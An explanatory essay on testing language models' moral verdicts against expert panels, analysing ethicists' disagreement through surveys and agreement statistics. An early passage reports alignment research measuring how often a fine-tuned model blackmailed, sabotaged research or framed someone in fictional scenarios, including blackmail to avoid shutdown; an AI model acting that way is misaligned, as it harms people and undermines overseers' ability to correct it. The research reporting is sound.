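# Disagreement among professional ethicists and the scoring of machine moral judgment by expert panels

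## What it means to score a model against a panel of ethicists

Expert-panel scoring tests the moral judgment of a language model, a program that has learned to write text by training on very large amounts of it. The tester gives the same moral cases to the model and to a panel of professional ethicists. Each replies with a verdict, such as "permissible", "wrong" or "do this", and the model scores a point whenever its verdict matches the panel's. Testers in medicine use expert panels in much the same way, but they can often check the experts too. If two dermatologists disagree about whether a mole is cancerous, someone can take a biopsy. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, point out that moral disputes usually have no equivalent check. The panel's votes have to serve as the standard, even though panels often split.

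The method matters more now that developers train models on moral advice that models wrote. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this. In each conversation in the "difficult advice" dataset, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight, and asks the assistant for help. The team divided Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, into sections and generated a scenario for each. Claude drafted and improved the user's message, wrote a reply under an instruction to follow the constitution, and then rewrote that reply with the relevant section in view. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the conversations, and the team then fine-tuned (further trained) Claude Sonnet 4 on them, so the generator (the model that writes the advice) and the student (the model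 trained on it) started as the same model.

The student did well on the tests Anthropic chose. In fictional scenarios that gave it an opening to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, it misbehaved about 1 percent of the time. When the team left out the final rewriting step, the rate was 19 percent. This gives some reason to think a student can outdo its generator, because the generator had the constitution in front of it and a second attempt at each reply, while the student learned to produce the improved reply at the first attempt. But Kutasov and colleagues measured success with those scenarios and an automated assessment of behavior. Few ethicists would disagree about whether an assistant may blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, so showing that the student judges hard cases better than the generator would require a different test.

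### The scoring procedure

Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, carried out the whole procedure on a small scale, with physicians in place of ethicists. They first collected 44 hypothetical cases about patient autonomy, each ending in a yes-or-no question. In one, a 79-year-old man with a history of heart attack has chest pain. He is distressed but knows who and where he is, and he refuses treatment. The question is whether the ambulance crew should take him to the nearest hospital.

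How far a panel agrees depends heavily on the choice of cases. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wanted clinical dilemmas with two medically reasonable answers. Physicians reviewed 110 candidates drafted by a language model, rejected 60 and heavily edited many of the other 50. A panel will split far more often on cases like these than on textbook examples of misconduct.

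Next the panel votes. The five physicians in the Mugu study answered without seeing each other's verdicts or the models'. Testers also have to decide who counts as an expert. For *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, the researchers looked for people with a doctorate related to moral philosophy or equivalent experience. Of the 53 they recruited, 64.2 percent had a doctorate, and the rest had a lower degree and professional experience in the field.

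The tester then turns the votes into an answer key, the verdict or verdicts that count as correct for each case. MedEthEx, an early program that learned from the rulings of a single medical ethicist, required one definite answer per case and could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Voting avoids this problem, at least in theory. Mugu and colleagues took the majority verdict. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset that crowdworkers wrote and checked, also used the majority vote but dropped the examples on which the checkers split, which makes the key cleaner and probably the test easier.

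In the last step, scoring, both models answer the same cases in the same wording, and the tester counts how often each one matches the panel. A model's answer to the same question can vary, so Chandak and colleagues put each case to each model ten times.

Mugu and colleagues did not fine-tune anything. They scored three models, tried to improve the answers by rewording the prompts, and scored them again:

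| Model | Matches before (of 44) | Matches after (of 44) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 27 | 39 |
| Gemini | 22 | 38 |
| LLaMA | 26 | 40 |

A raw count of matches can mislead. Gemini at first matched the panel on half the cases, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0. The later gains in agreement are also less impressive than they look, because the team kept revising the prompts on the same 44 cases until the number of mismatches stopped falling. One revision came close to supplying the answer. Gemini had said that a surgeon could go ahead with a non-urgent operation on a nine-year-old whom a teacher had brought in. The reworded question asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", and Gemini switched to no. A fair test needs fixed wording and cases that were not used to prepare the model.

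### Three claims about the result

Suppose a generator matches the panel's answer key on 70 cases out of 100 and its student matches it on 76. The most modest claim is that the student matches the panel more often than the generator does. The scores are direct evidence for this claim whether or not the panel is right, though the tester still has to show that the six-case gap is more than luck.

The stronger claim that a model matches the panel more often than a single ethicist does requires another number, the score an individual ethicist would get on the same test. That ethicist's own vote must not have helped make the answer key. Published comparisons are often looser. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), three leading models matched the human majority on 88.3 to 88.9 percent of labels, and agreement among the human annotators was 88.1 percent. These figures are not directly comparable,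 because the first compares a model with a majority and the second compares annotators with one another. A majority is easier to match. If four out of five annotators say "wrong", a model that says "wrong" matches the majority completely but still disagrees with one annotator in five. The models also tended to base their verdicts on different moral grounds from the humans'.

The most ambitious claim is that the model judges better than the panel. A score against the panel's own key cannot establish this. Every departure from the panel counts as a mistake, so a model with better judgment would lose a point each time it was right and the panel was wrong. Even a model with perfect judgment could not expect aiull score against an imperfect key. A perfect match would not establish the claim either. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) draws a comparison with a system that predicts exactly how people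 will answer mathematical questions, including their common errors. Such a system would be poor at mathematics because it would repeat those errors, even though it predicted people's answers perfectly.

Evidence for the ambitious claim therefore has to come from something other than the match rate, possibly from examining the standard itself. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined the MoReBench rubrics, which are expert-written lists of criteria that good reasoning about a case should meet. They found that 44 percent of the rubrics broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general, and that rewriting these raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. Some of the models' apparent weakness was therefore due to flaws in the experts' rubrics. This still falls far short of showing that the models reason better than the experts, and Zhu and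 Lazar relied on other language models for much of the matching and grading.

People tend to conflate these claims in public discussion. Scientific American reported on a study by Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues in which 900 people recruited online compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice by Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the "Ethicist" column in The New York Times. They rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The researchers wrote that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning", and The Decoder reported in its headline that the model outperformed human experts in general. But the study compared the model with one expert, not a panel, and the raters were members of the public. It is decent evidence about whose advice readers prefer, but it doesn't support any of the three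 claims.

### Pairwise agreement

The simplest measure of a panel's division is pairwise agreement, the chance that two members drawn at random give the same verdict on a case. Five members form ten pairs (5 × 4 ÷ 2). If the vote is unanimous, all ten pairs agree. On a 4-1 vote, the four members of the majority form six agreeing pairs and the dissenter agrees with nobody, so 6 of the 10 pairs agree. On a 3-2 vote, the majority forms three agreeing pairs and the minority forms one, so 4 of the 10 agree.

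| Vote | Agreeing pairs | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5-0 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| 4-1 | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| 3-2 | 4 of 10 | 40% |

Among five voters, a single dissenter lowers pairwise agreement from 100 percent to 60. With two possible verdicts it cannot fall below 40 percent, so 79 percent is weaker agreement than it sounds. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* reports 79 percent for five language models that answered 59 medical ethics cases. Of the 590 pairs of answers, 466 agreed, and the kappa was 0.55.

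An average over many cases can also hide where the disagreement lies. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models gave the same verdict on 79 of 100 scenarios. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed, which works out to roughly fifteen 4-1 votes and six 3-2 votes. Pairwise agreement across all 100 scenarios averages about 90 percent, and a reader could not tell from that figure alone that the models disagreed on about a fifth of them.

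### What a split vote can mean

Pairwise agreement measures the size of a split but not its cause. The case may have a right answer that some panel members missed. If so, the Condorcet jury theorem, which Schuster and Kilov discuss, gives a reason to use a larger panel. If voters err independently and each is right more often than not, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as voters are added. For example, if each of five ethicists is right 70 percent of the time on two-way questions, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time.

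The benefit depends on the margin of the vote. Under the same assumptions, and if both verdicts were equally likely at the outset, a unanimous verdict is right almost 99 percent of the time and a 4-1 majority about 93 percent. A 3-2 majority is right only 70 percent of the time, no better than one ethicist alone. If the six cases on which the student gained over its generator were all 3-2 votes, the student would have moved toward the truth on about four of them and away from it on about two.

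If disagreement among ethicists reflects error, a model that learns from them could in principle become more accurate than they are. Schuster and Kilov illustrate the argument with face recognition. A system trained on clear photographs that people have labeled correctly can then identify blurred faces that people cannot. A model might likewise learn from easy moral cases and go on to solve hard ones. Schuster and Kilov reject the extension to controversial moral questions. Their doubts are hard to answer because testers can check a blurred face against the person's known identity, but have no comparable way to check a moral answer, as a biopsy can check a diagnosis.

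The panel members may also disagree about principles, without any of them having made a slip. Moral philosophy has three main families of theory. Consequentialism holds that the rightness of an act depends on how good its consequences are. Deontology holds that people have duties and rights which a better outcome does not automatically override. Virtue ethics starts from character and focuses on what an honest, kind or courageous person would do. In the case of the man with chest pain, a consequentialist might give most weight to his chance of survival, a deontologist to his right to refuse, and a virtue ethicist to what a compassionate and respectful medic would do. But verdicts do not follow mechanically from the theories. A consequentialist may also want the crew to respect the refusal, because patients who fear force may stop calling ambulances.

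Schuster and Kilov follow the philosopher John Rawls in treating such reasonable disagreement as permanent in modern societies. More careful thought will not necessarily remove it, and when it persists, the majority verdict depends on who sat on the panel. If three members lean toward consequentialism and two toward deontology, a 3-2 vote may simply reflect that split, and replacing one member could reverse the answer key. The student's six extra matches would show that it had moved closer to this panel's prevailing outlook, which only people who share that outlook will call an improvement.

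A split may also mean that more than one answer is acceptable. Clinical ethicists commonly use four principles: respect for the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The framework deliberately does not rank them. Chandak and colleagues put their 50 dilemmas to 25 physicians, and in 24 of them neither option won more than 70 percent of the votes. The cases were meant to divide opinion, so the result is weak evidence of how often physicians disagree in ordinary practice. But if both recommendations were reasonable, a model that sides with the minority has made no mistake, and the six extra matches on close votes are not evidence of better or worse judgment.

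Most of the models in that study gave nearly the same recommendation every time, and their occasional variation was unrelated to how divided the physicians were. Each answer might be defensible by itself, but Chandak and colleagues worry about the total effect, because a single model that advises very many patients would apply its own priorities to all of them, whereas a patient choosing among physicians would find a range of priorities.

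Testers can sometimes rule out the possibility that people disagreed because they misread the case. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged 100 everyday dilemmas. They agreed almost perfectly about which option was best for the person described, with a kappa of 0.92. They agreed much less about which action was preferable overall, with a kappa between 0.32 and 0.36, and any two of them gave the same answer in about two cases in three. They evidently understood the situations in much the same way but disagreed about what ought to happen. We cannot tell from these figures whether one of them weighed the considerations badly, whether they held different principles, or whether both actions were acceptable, and a single set of cases may well contain disagreements of all these kinds.

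## How far philosophers and bioethicists disagree in surveys

Surveys of whole professions give the broadest view of how a panel of ethicists is likely to divide. In the largest, *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers worldwide, of whom 1,785 (23 percent) completed the questionnaire. All respondents received 40 main questions. Each of 60 additional questions went to a random sixth of respondents, and anyone could choose to answer the rest.

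Respondents could accept an answer or lean toward it, and the published percentages combine the two. They could also endorse several answers, write in their own or say they were undecided. The percentages exclude people who skipped a question or felt too unfamiliar with it to answer.

### Theories and verdicts

Philosophers divided almost evenly among the three main families of moral theory. Virtue ethics attracted 37.0 percent, deontology 32.1 percent and consequentialism 30.6 percent. About 15 percent of respondents endorsed more than one theory and 18.2 percent gave some other answer, so it is a coincidence that the three figures add up to nearly 100. About two-thirds chose exactly one of the three. Two people drawn at random from this group would share a theory about 34 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if the group were evenly split.

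Respondents agreed more about whether moral questions have right answers. Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, was supported by 62.1 percent, and anti-realism by 26.1 percent. For a realist, a split vote on a moral case normally means that somebody is mistaken. But 70.2 percent of those who answered a separate question thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. Many philosophers probably hold both views and would accept that a colleague can be wrong about a case without having reasoned badly.

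The survey also included two well-known cases in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the trolley problem, turning a switch would send the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one person. 63.4 percent of respondents said one ought to switch, 13.3 percent said one ought not to, and 23.4 percent gave another answer. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. 22.0 percent would push, 56.0 percent would not, and 22.0 percent gave another answer.

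The near-even division over theories therefore does not extend to verdicts. Those who would switch outnumber those who would not by almost five to one, which means many philosophers with different theories must agree about the switch. People who share a theory can also disagree. Consequentialists seem to have reason to push the man, because one death is better than five, but more respondents were consequentialists than said they would push. Even if everyone who would push were a consequentialist, more than a quarter of the consequentialists did not say they would. A tester who recruits equal numbers from each school of thought can't assume that the verdicts will divide by school.

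Small changes to a case can also change people's answers. The number of lives at stake is the same in both trolley cases, yet at least 41 percent of respondents chose to switch but did not choose to push. A panel's vote on one case would therefore be a poor guide to its vote on the other.

Philosophers were more divided over what people may eat. In ordinary circumstances, 48.0 percent thought it permissible to eat both animals and animal products such as milk and eggs, 26.5 percent thought only the products permissible, and 18.4 percent thought neither was. If the same people had faced two separate yes-or-no questions and answered consistently, they would have split 48.0 percent to 44.9 on meat and 74.5 percent to 18.4 on milk and eggs. A tester who divides one moderately divisive question in this way can therefore end up with one very divisive question and one fairly easy one.

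Abortion drew the widest agreement of any practical moral issue in the additional questions. Asked about a first-trimester abortion with no special circumstances, 81.7 percent answered "permissible" and 13.1 percent "impermissible". On capital punishment, 75.1 percent answered "impermissible" and 17.7 percent "permissible". On human genetic engineering, 64.2 percent answered "permissible" and 19.5 percent "impermissible".

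More theoretical questions usually produced smaller majorities. Asked what makes a life go well, 53.2 percent favored an "objective list", the view that some things are good for a person whether or not that person wants or enjoys them, while 18.6 percent favored the satisfaction of desires and 12.7 percent favored pleasure or the quality of experience. A majority of 54.6 percent thought morality rests on general principles, while 33.7 percent were particularists, who doubt that such principles can settle what to do in particular cases. On environmental ethics, 50.7 percent rejected a human-centered view and 42.2 percent accepted one.

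### From percentages to pairwise agreement

Pairwise agreement is the chance that two people drawn at random give the same answer, which equals the sum of the squared shares of all the answers. The chance that both say "switch" is 0.634 × 0.634, or about 0.40. The chance is about 0.02 for "don't switch" and 0.05 for "other", so pairwise agreement is about 0.47.

On a small panel, this formula gives a slightly higher result than counting pairs because it also counts each person as agreeing with themselves. In a 4-1 vote, the shares are 80 and 20 percent, and their squares add up to 0.68, but only 6 of the 10 actual pairs agree. With more than a thousand respondents, the difference hardly matters. If a tester drew five-member panels at random from the respondents, the average share of agreeing pairs would match the survey figure.

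The table below applies the formula to five practical questions. One column counts "other" as an answer, and the last column excludes everyone who gave it. I rescaled the shares where rounding or multiple answers made the total differ slightly from 100 percent.

| Question | Most common answer | Opposite answer | Other | Agreement with "other" | Agreement without "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
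| Abortion | 81.7% | 13.1% | 5.4% | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Capital punishment | 75.1% | 17.7% | 7.1% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Genetic engineering | 64.2% | 19.5% | 16.1% | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Trolley | 63.4% | 13.3% | 23.4% | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Footbridge | 56.0% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 0.41 | 0.60 |

Philosophers agree less about the trolley case than about genetic engineering or capital punishment when "other" answers are included, but more when they are excluded. This is because the trolley case had the most respondents who chose neither standard answer, while those who did choose one mostly agreed.

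Neither column is quite right. Including "other" as a single answer counts any two people who gave it as agreeing, although one may be undecided and the other may have written in a detailed view. If we count them as agreeing with nobody, the trolley figure falls from 0.47 to 0.42. Leaving these people out assumes that they would have divided in the same proportions as everyone else if made to choose, but agreement would be 0.77 if all of them had chosen to switch and 0.54 if all of them had refused.

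Part of the rise from 0.47 to 0.71 also comes from removing one of the possible answers, which raises the minimum level of agreement regardless of respondents' moral views. In a large group, that minimum is one-third with three possible answers and one-half with two.

A test designer has to choose which answers the panel may give. If every ethicist has to answer yes or no, agreement will look more like the last column, but some of the votes will come from people who thought both answers were wrong or the question gave too little detail. If the ethicists may answer "neither" or "it depends", agreement will usually look lower. The model should be given the same options as the panel, and a published agreement figure means little unless the tester reports the options.

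### Changes since 2009

Bourget and Chalmers first ran the survey in 2009, when 931 philosophers from 99 leading departments answered 30 questions. They warn against comparing the headline results with those from 2020, because the 2020 survey reached a much broader population and made it easier to endorse several answers. For a fairer comparison, they used the 2020 responses from 100 similar departments, where 648 of 2,407 philosophers (27 percent) had completed the survey.

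They measure change as a "swing". On a question with two main answers, a swing of three points toward one answer changes the gap between them by six points. Of the five practical questions above, only the trolley problem appeared in both rounds. The swing was 3.1 points toward not switching, so the majority in favor of switching had its lead reduced by about six points.

The movement was larger among people who took part both times. They swung 5.9 points toward not switching, the largest swing on any question, 4.4 points toward virtue ethics and 4.0 points away from consequentialism. Most other swings in this group were below two points. Bourget and Chalmers take these small swings as support for the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views. The swings are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because a swing measures only net change and would be zero if 50 people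 abandoned a view and another 50 adopted it.

Philosophers came no closer to agreement after eleven more years of argument, at least on the trolley problem. The survey results fit the view that some moral disagreement is permanent, but they also fit a slow shift toward a better answer that has so far persuaded only some of the profession. Bourget and Chalmers themselves do not treat the majority view as a guide to the truth, because they think it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

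### The views of bioethicists

The PhilPapers figures combine ethicists with logicians, historians of philosophy and other philosophers. Ethicists might agree more than their colleagues because they know the arguments better, or less because they know more objections. Two other surveys cover bioethicists, who study the ethics of medicine and the life sciences and are closer to the people a tester would recruit.

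Pierson, Gibert and colleagues (2024) reported the results of the Views in Bioethics Survey in *Bioethicists Today*. They contacted 1,713 people who had either presented at the main US bioethics conference in 2021 or 2022 or belonged to a US training program in the field, and 824 (48 percent) completed the survey. The pairwise figures in the table assume that everyone who did not answer "permissible" answered "impermissible".

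| Practice | Permissible | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 87% | 0.77 |
| Paying for organs such as kidneys | 15% | 0.75 |
| Selecting embryos to avoid a somewhat painful medical condition | 82% | 0.70 |
| Selecting embryos for traits such as eye color or height | 22% | 0.66 |
| Helping patients to end their own lives at their request | 59% | 0.52 |

Two randomly chosen bioethicists agree about assisted dying only slightly more than half the time. Bioethicists' answers also depend on the details of a practice, as answers did in the trolley problem. Most bioethicists reject payment for organs, but according to a summary by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, they are more divided over paying blood donors.

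The survey offered four answers on each practice, but the table merges them into two, so it also hides differences of degree. Readers of *Survey: bioethicists' views on bioethical issues*, the researchers' online summary of their results, discussed the finer breakdown. The 87 percent who accepted abortion consisted of 41 percent who called it always or almost always permissible, the strongest option, and 46 percent who chose a more qualified answer. Agreement on abortion falls from 0.77 to about 0.39 if it requires the same answer out of four. A tester who lets a panel express degrees of approval will have to decide whether "usually permissible" and "always permissible" count as the same verdict.

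The choice of answer options may even have created an apparent consensus on one question, which asked at what age it is most important to prevent a death. About 63 percent answered that it is equally important at any age. The result surprised some readers and the lead researcher. One reader argued that nobody would be indifferent between giving one person an extra hour of life and giving another 30 more years, and found it strange not to apply the same logic to a 20-year-old and a 100-year-old. The researcher suggested that people who found it hard to choose among a baby, a ten-year-old and a 25-year-old, for example, had used "equally important" to mean "unsure". She suspected that many more people would have said age matters if they had been asked a plain yes-or-no question. Anyone who used the 63 percent figure to write an answer key for cases about scarce medical resources might therefore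 be scoring models against a consensus created by the answer options.

Agreement on a verdict can also hide disagreement about the reasons for it. Almost every bioethicist in the survey thought that blindness is a disadvantage, but 59 percent thought it would be a disadvantage even in a justly designed society, and 40 percent thought it is one only because society is unjust. Two bioethicists drawn at random would agree about the reason only half the time.

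The survey also covered medical research. According to *Bioethicists' Perspectives on Ethical Research*, respondents broadly opposed publishing instructions for making viruses that could cause a pandemic. They were divided over restrictions on research involving pregnant adults and over whether a trial in a low-income country may rely on the local standard of care, which can mean giving the comparison group the usual treatment there rather than the best treatment available anywhere. Views varied with gender, academic background and broader moral commitments.

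### A second sample

In *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*, Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024) compared these results with their own survey. They contacted people who had published in any of nine bioethics journals in 2021, along with editors and board members of those journals and ten others. Two hundred scholars, probably including many from outside the United States, rated 60 statements on a five-point scale.

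The strongest agreement reported in the comparison was about refusing treatment. Ninety-five percent of these scholars agreed that patients should be allowed to refuse treatment that would benefit them, which gives a pairwise agreement of about 0.90. Pierson and colleagues found their strongest consensus on nearly the same point, with respondents opposing giving life-saving care to an adult who is capable of making the decision and has refused it.

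Several other statements had more than 80 percent on one side. Räsänen and colleagues found that 83.5 percent accepted a moral duty to be vaccinated, 83 percent thought the United States should adopt universal healthcare, and 85.5 percent rejected the death penalty. Other statements divided the scholars much more:

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Took no side | Agreement among those who took a side |
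|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using any animals in biomedical research is wrong | 13.5% | 78.5% | 8% | 0.75 |
| Abortion is permissible | 77.5% | 20.5% | 2% | 0.67 |
| Disability is a mere difference, not a medical condition | 26.5% | 61.5% | 12% | 0.58 |
| Using great apes in biomedical research is permissible | 33% | 52% | 15% | 0.52 |
| Trans women should be allowed to compete in women's sports | 28% | 44% | 28% | 0.52 |
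| Trans women are real women, and trans men real men | 40.5% | 31.5% | 28% | 0.51 |
| Puberty blockers should be allowed for children with gender dysphoria | 35% | 33.5% | 31.5% | 0.50 |

Räsänen and colleagues describe the three statements about transgender issues as the most divisive. This holds when all answers are counted, but among respondents who took a side, research on great apes was about as divisive as women's sports. The transgender questions stand out mainly because around three in ten respondents could not say or did not know enough about the issue. That alone may make a panel unfit to score a case, and recruiting people who know the subject might help. It would help much less with great apes, where 85 percent of respondents already had a view.

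The two bioethics surveys sometimes produced different figures. In their US survey, Pierson and colleagues found 59 percent in favor of letting clinicians help patients to end their own lives. In their journal survey, Räsänen and colleagues found 73.5 percent in favor of voluntary active euthanasia, in which the doctor performs the act that causes death. The higher figure is unexpected because many people find active euthanasia harder to accept than assisted dying. The surveys drew their samples from different places and worded their questions differently, and either could explain the result. Support for abortion was higher in the US survey, at 87 percent, than in the journal survey, at 77.5 percent.

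The surveys also don't suggest that specialists in ethics consistently agree more than philosophers in general. The share of philosophers who accepted abortion, 81.7 percent, falls between the two figures for bioethicists. Bioethicists agreed more on capital punishment, with 85.5 percent opposed, compared with 75.1 percent of philosophers. These comparisons are rough, because the PhilPapers question specified a first-trimester abortion, while the bioethicists considered abortion in general. Still, if expertise in ethics reliably produced consensus, we would expect a clearer difference.

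### Religion and other sources of disagreement

Religious belief accounts for much of the division over abortion and euthanasia. In the journal survey, 60.5 percent of theists disagreed that abortion is permissible, compared with 10 percent of atheists. The gap was wider for voluntary active euthanasia, where 75 percent of theists and 3.7 percent of atheists disagreed that it is permissible. Pierson and colleagues found that fewer than half of very religious bioethicists accepted abortion, while the less religious overwhelmingly did.

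These figures allow a rough estimate of how often different pairs would agree, if we treat everyone who did not disagree with a statement as agreeing with it:

| Pair | Abortion | Euthanasia |
|---|---|---|
| Two atheists | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Two theists | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| An atheist and a theist | 0.42 | 0.27 |

An atheist and a theist would agree on euthanasia only about one time in four. A panel of only atheists would appear highly reliable on this subject, but much of its agreement would come from how the tester chose its members.

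Religion is much less useful for predicting philosophers' views in general. In the PhilPapers data, belief in God tied with physicalism about the mind as the best single predictor of the other answers, but it explained only 3.5 percent of the variation in them. Ten well-chosen answers together explained 11.9 percent. Pierson and colleagues found that bioethicists' broader moral commitments predicted their views on particular issues, but such a link can be real and still leave most of the variation unexplained. Philosophers do not seem to fall into a few camps whose verdicts an outsider could predict, so a tester who wants to know how a panel member would judge a case has to ask.

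### Why agreement may not indicate truth

A large majority is more convincing when its members reached their views independently. Pierson and colleagues found that bioethicists were less diverse than the US population and even than other academic disciplines. They also found that bioethicists were more likely than the public to accept abortion and less likely to support compensating organ donors. Expertise might explain these differences, but so might a shared education and outlook. If bioethicists share a bias, adding more of them to a panel will not cancel it out, and the usual mathematical argument for trusting a majority vote no longer applies.

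Readers of the online summary argued about these results. One noted that 87 percent of bioethicists accepted abortion while 78 percent rejected selecting embryos for non-medical traits, so at least 65 percent must hold both views. The reader thought it very hard to justify allowing someone to end a pregnancy for almost any reason while forbidding a choice among embryos of about 60 cells, and suspected that bioethicists had answered the abortion question politically.

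Another reader replied that a pregnant woman has a strong interest in controlling her own body, and that this interest is absent when someone chooses an embryo in a laboratory. The critic answered that people also have such an interest in deciding which embryo a doctor implants in them. A different defense was that an abortion prevents a person from existing, while embryo selection affects the whole life of a person who will exist. But choosing a different embryo means a different child is born, so it is unclear whom the choice could have harmed.

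I think the majority's position is at least defensible, because accepting abortion in general does not commit anyone to accepting it for every motive. But the dispute shows why strong agreement does not settle whether the panel is right. A model that learned both majority verdicts would score well on both questions, even though a critic of the profession would consider those verdicts inconsistent.

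### Limits of the surveys

The questions in these surveys are harder than moral questions in general. Bourget and Chalmers wanted topics that at least half of their target population would know, and Räsänen and colleagues chose issues that bioethics journals often discuss. These criteria tend to leave out easy questions, such as whether it is wrong to torture a stranger for fun. A figure of 0.60 or 0.70 for a contested issue is therefore little evidence of how often ethicists agree in everyday life. It is more relevant to a test of machine judgment if the test also concentrates on hard cases.

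Low response rates matter more for some findings than for others. About half of the people whom Pierson and colleagues contacted did not complete the survey. If only 40 percent of those nonrespondents would have accepted assisted dying, support in the whole group would be 49 percent instead of 59, just short of a majority. Abortion would lose its majority only if fewer than about 16 percent of nonrespondents accepted it, which is hard to believe.

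The PhilPapers response rate was lower, but Bourget and Chalmers could check for some of the resulting bias because they had information about people who did not reply. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were 1.54 times as common among respondents as in the target population, and women were underrepresented. Correcting for specialization and gender made little difference to the practical moral questions. Support for abortion fell from 79.0 to 77.7 percent, opposition to capital punishment rose from 73.9 to 75.4 percent, and support for genetic engineering fell from 56.3 to 53.1 percent. These are percentages of all respondents, including those who skipped the question. The correction would not remove bias if philosophers with unusual views were less likely to reply than colleagues of the same gender and specialization.

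All three samples also lean toward English-speaking academia. About 80 percent of the PhilPapers respondents worked in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Ireland. Outside those countries, Bourget and Chalmers invited only philosophers who publish in English, and they included no questions from non-Western traditions. Ethicists elsewhere might well disagree with these respondents more than the respondents disagree with one another.

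Even within the United States, the people who answer such surveys may not represent everyone who does ethical work. In *ASBH and the VIBeS Survey*, Schonfeld (2024), then president of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, objected that Pierson and colleagues had probably surveyed too many academics. She cited an estimate that as many as 32,000 people do ethics work in US hospitals. Their views may be more varied or closer to the public's, though Schonfeld concedes that they may not be. The choice of questions can also affect how much disagreement a survey finds, and Schonfeld would have liked questions about health disparities and structural racism in place of some of the familiar ones about embryos and assisted dying.

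Finally, most of these questions are about general practices, while a panel has to judge particular cases. Bioethicists overwhelmingly agree, for example, that a capable adult may refuse life-saving care, but the survey question stated that the patient was capable. The ambulance crew called to the man with chest pain would have to work out whether he was capable, and two ethicists who accept the principle could still disagree about whether to take him to the hospital.

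## How often ethicists agree about the same case

The best evidence of how a panel will vote on a case comes from studies in which several experts judged the same case. Medicine is the natural place to look for such studies, because many hospitals have ethics consultants, who advise staff, patients and families about moral problems in a patient's care.

### Ethics consultants and unconscious patients

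A survey published in 1993 asked people at an annual meeting of the Society for Bioethics Consultation whether they would recommend continuing life-prolonging treatment for seven hypothetical patients. Each patient was in a persistent vegetative state, in which a person may be awake but shows no sign of awareness. The cases differed in what the patient had written in an advance directive (instructions about future care) and in what the family wanted. The sample was 154 people, with a response rate of 77 percent. Of those who replied, 81 percent sat on ethics committees and 62 percent worked as ethics consultants.

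The respondents broadly agreed about only one of the seven cases, and their recommendations on the other six varied widely. In the case they agreed about, the directive and the family both favored stopping treatment, and 93 percent recommended stopping all of it, which gives a pairwise agreement of about 0.87. A panel of five drawn at random from the respondents would still be unanimous only about 70 percent of the time (0.93 to the fifth power).

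The respondents had all read the same descriptions, so missing facts are unlikely to explain much of the disagreement. The patient's wishes mattered to them, but no respondent followed the directive in every case. They also gave weight to the family's wishes, the use of scarce resources and the law. Their recommendations varied with what they would want for themselves in a vegetative state. This makes such votes harder to use as a standard, because whether a consultant would want to be kept alive is weak evidence of what another patient should get.

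The researchers compared the recommendations with several published guidelines, but found most of the guidelines too equivocal to settle who was right. The survey is more than 30 years old, and today's consultants might agree more, especially where the law has become clearer. It still shows that consultants can disagree about cases that look simple.

### Consultants and clinicians in Japan

*Comparison of ethical judgments exhibited by clients and ethics consultants in Japan* (Nagao, Kadooka and Asai, 2014) covers all 60 real requests that a free national ethics consultation service handled between October 2006 and October 2011. Most requests came from doctors, nurses and other hospital staff, and a few from patients' families. The service had 25 volunteers from clinical ethics, medicine, nursing, law and psychology. A team, typically of three to five volunteers, discussed each request by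 e-mail, usually for about a week, and sent back advice that its members had agreed on.

The researchers compared the opinion in each request with the team's reply:

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Same opinion and same reasoning | 10 |
| Same opinion but different reasoning | 16 |
| Different opinions | 9 |
| No comparison possible, because the client's opinion was unclear or the team made no decision | 23 |
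| Other | 2 |

In the 35 cases where both sides took a position, they reached the same conclusion in 26 (74 percent), but for the same reasons in only 10 (29 percent).

One request concerned a man in his sixties with advanced kidney cancer. He had agreed to stop cancer treatment before entering a hospice, but then changed his mind. His family asked whether the staff could give him salt water and tell him it was a drug, to keep up his hope. The staff thought the cancer treatment had to stop, partly because ward rules forbade it, and were unsure about the placebo. The team also thought it reasonable to stop treatment, because he was dying and stopping would reduce his suffering. But it rejected the placebo as a deception that would violate his right to decide for himself. The staff and the team would have appeared to agree fully on a test that covered only the cancer treatment.

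In another case, the two sides reached opposite conclusions. A patient in their eighties with severe lung disease had already been on a ventilator twice. While off it, the patient had asked to be allowed to die, and the family did not want the patient ventilated again. The clinicians favored putting a breathing tube through the neck if the patient got worse. The team thought the patient was unlikely to survive either way and leaned toward comfort care, but it told the clinicians to confirm what the patient and family wanted.

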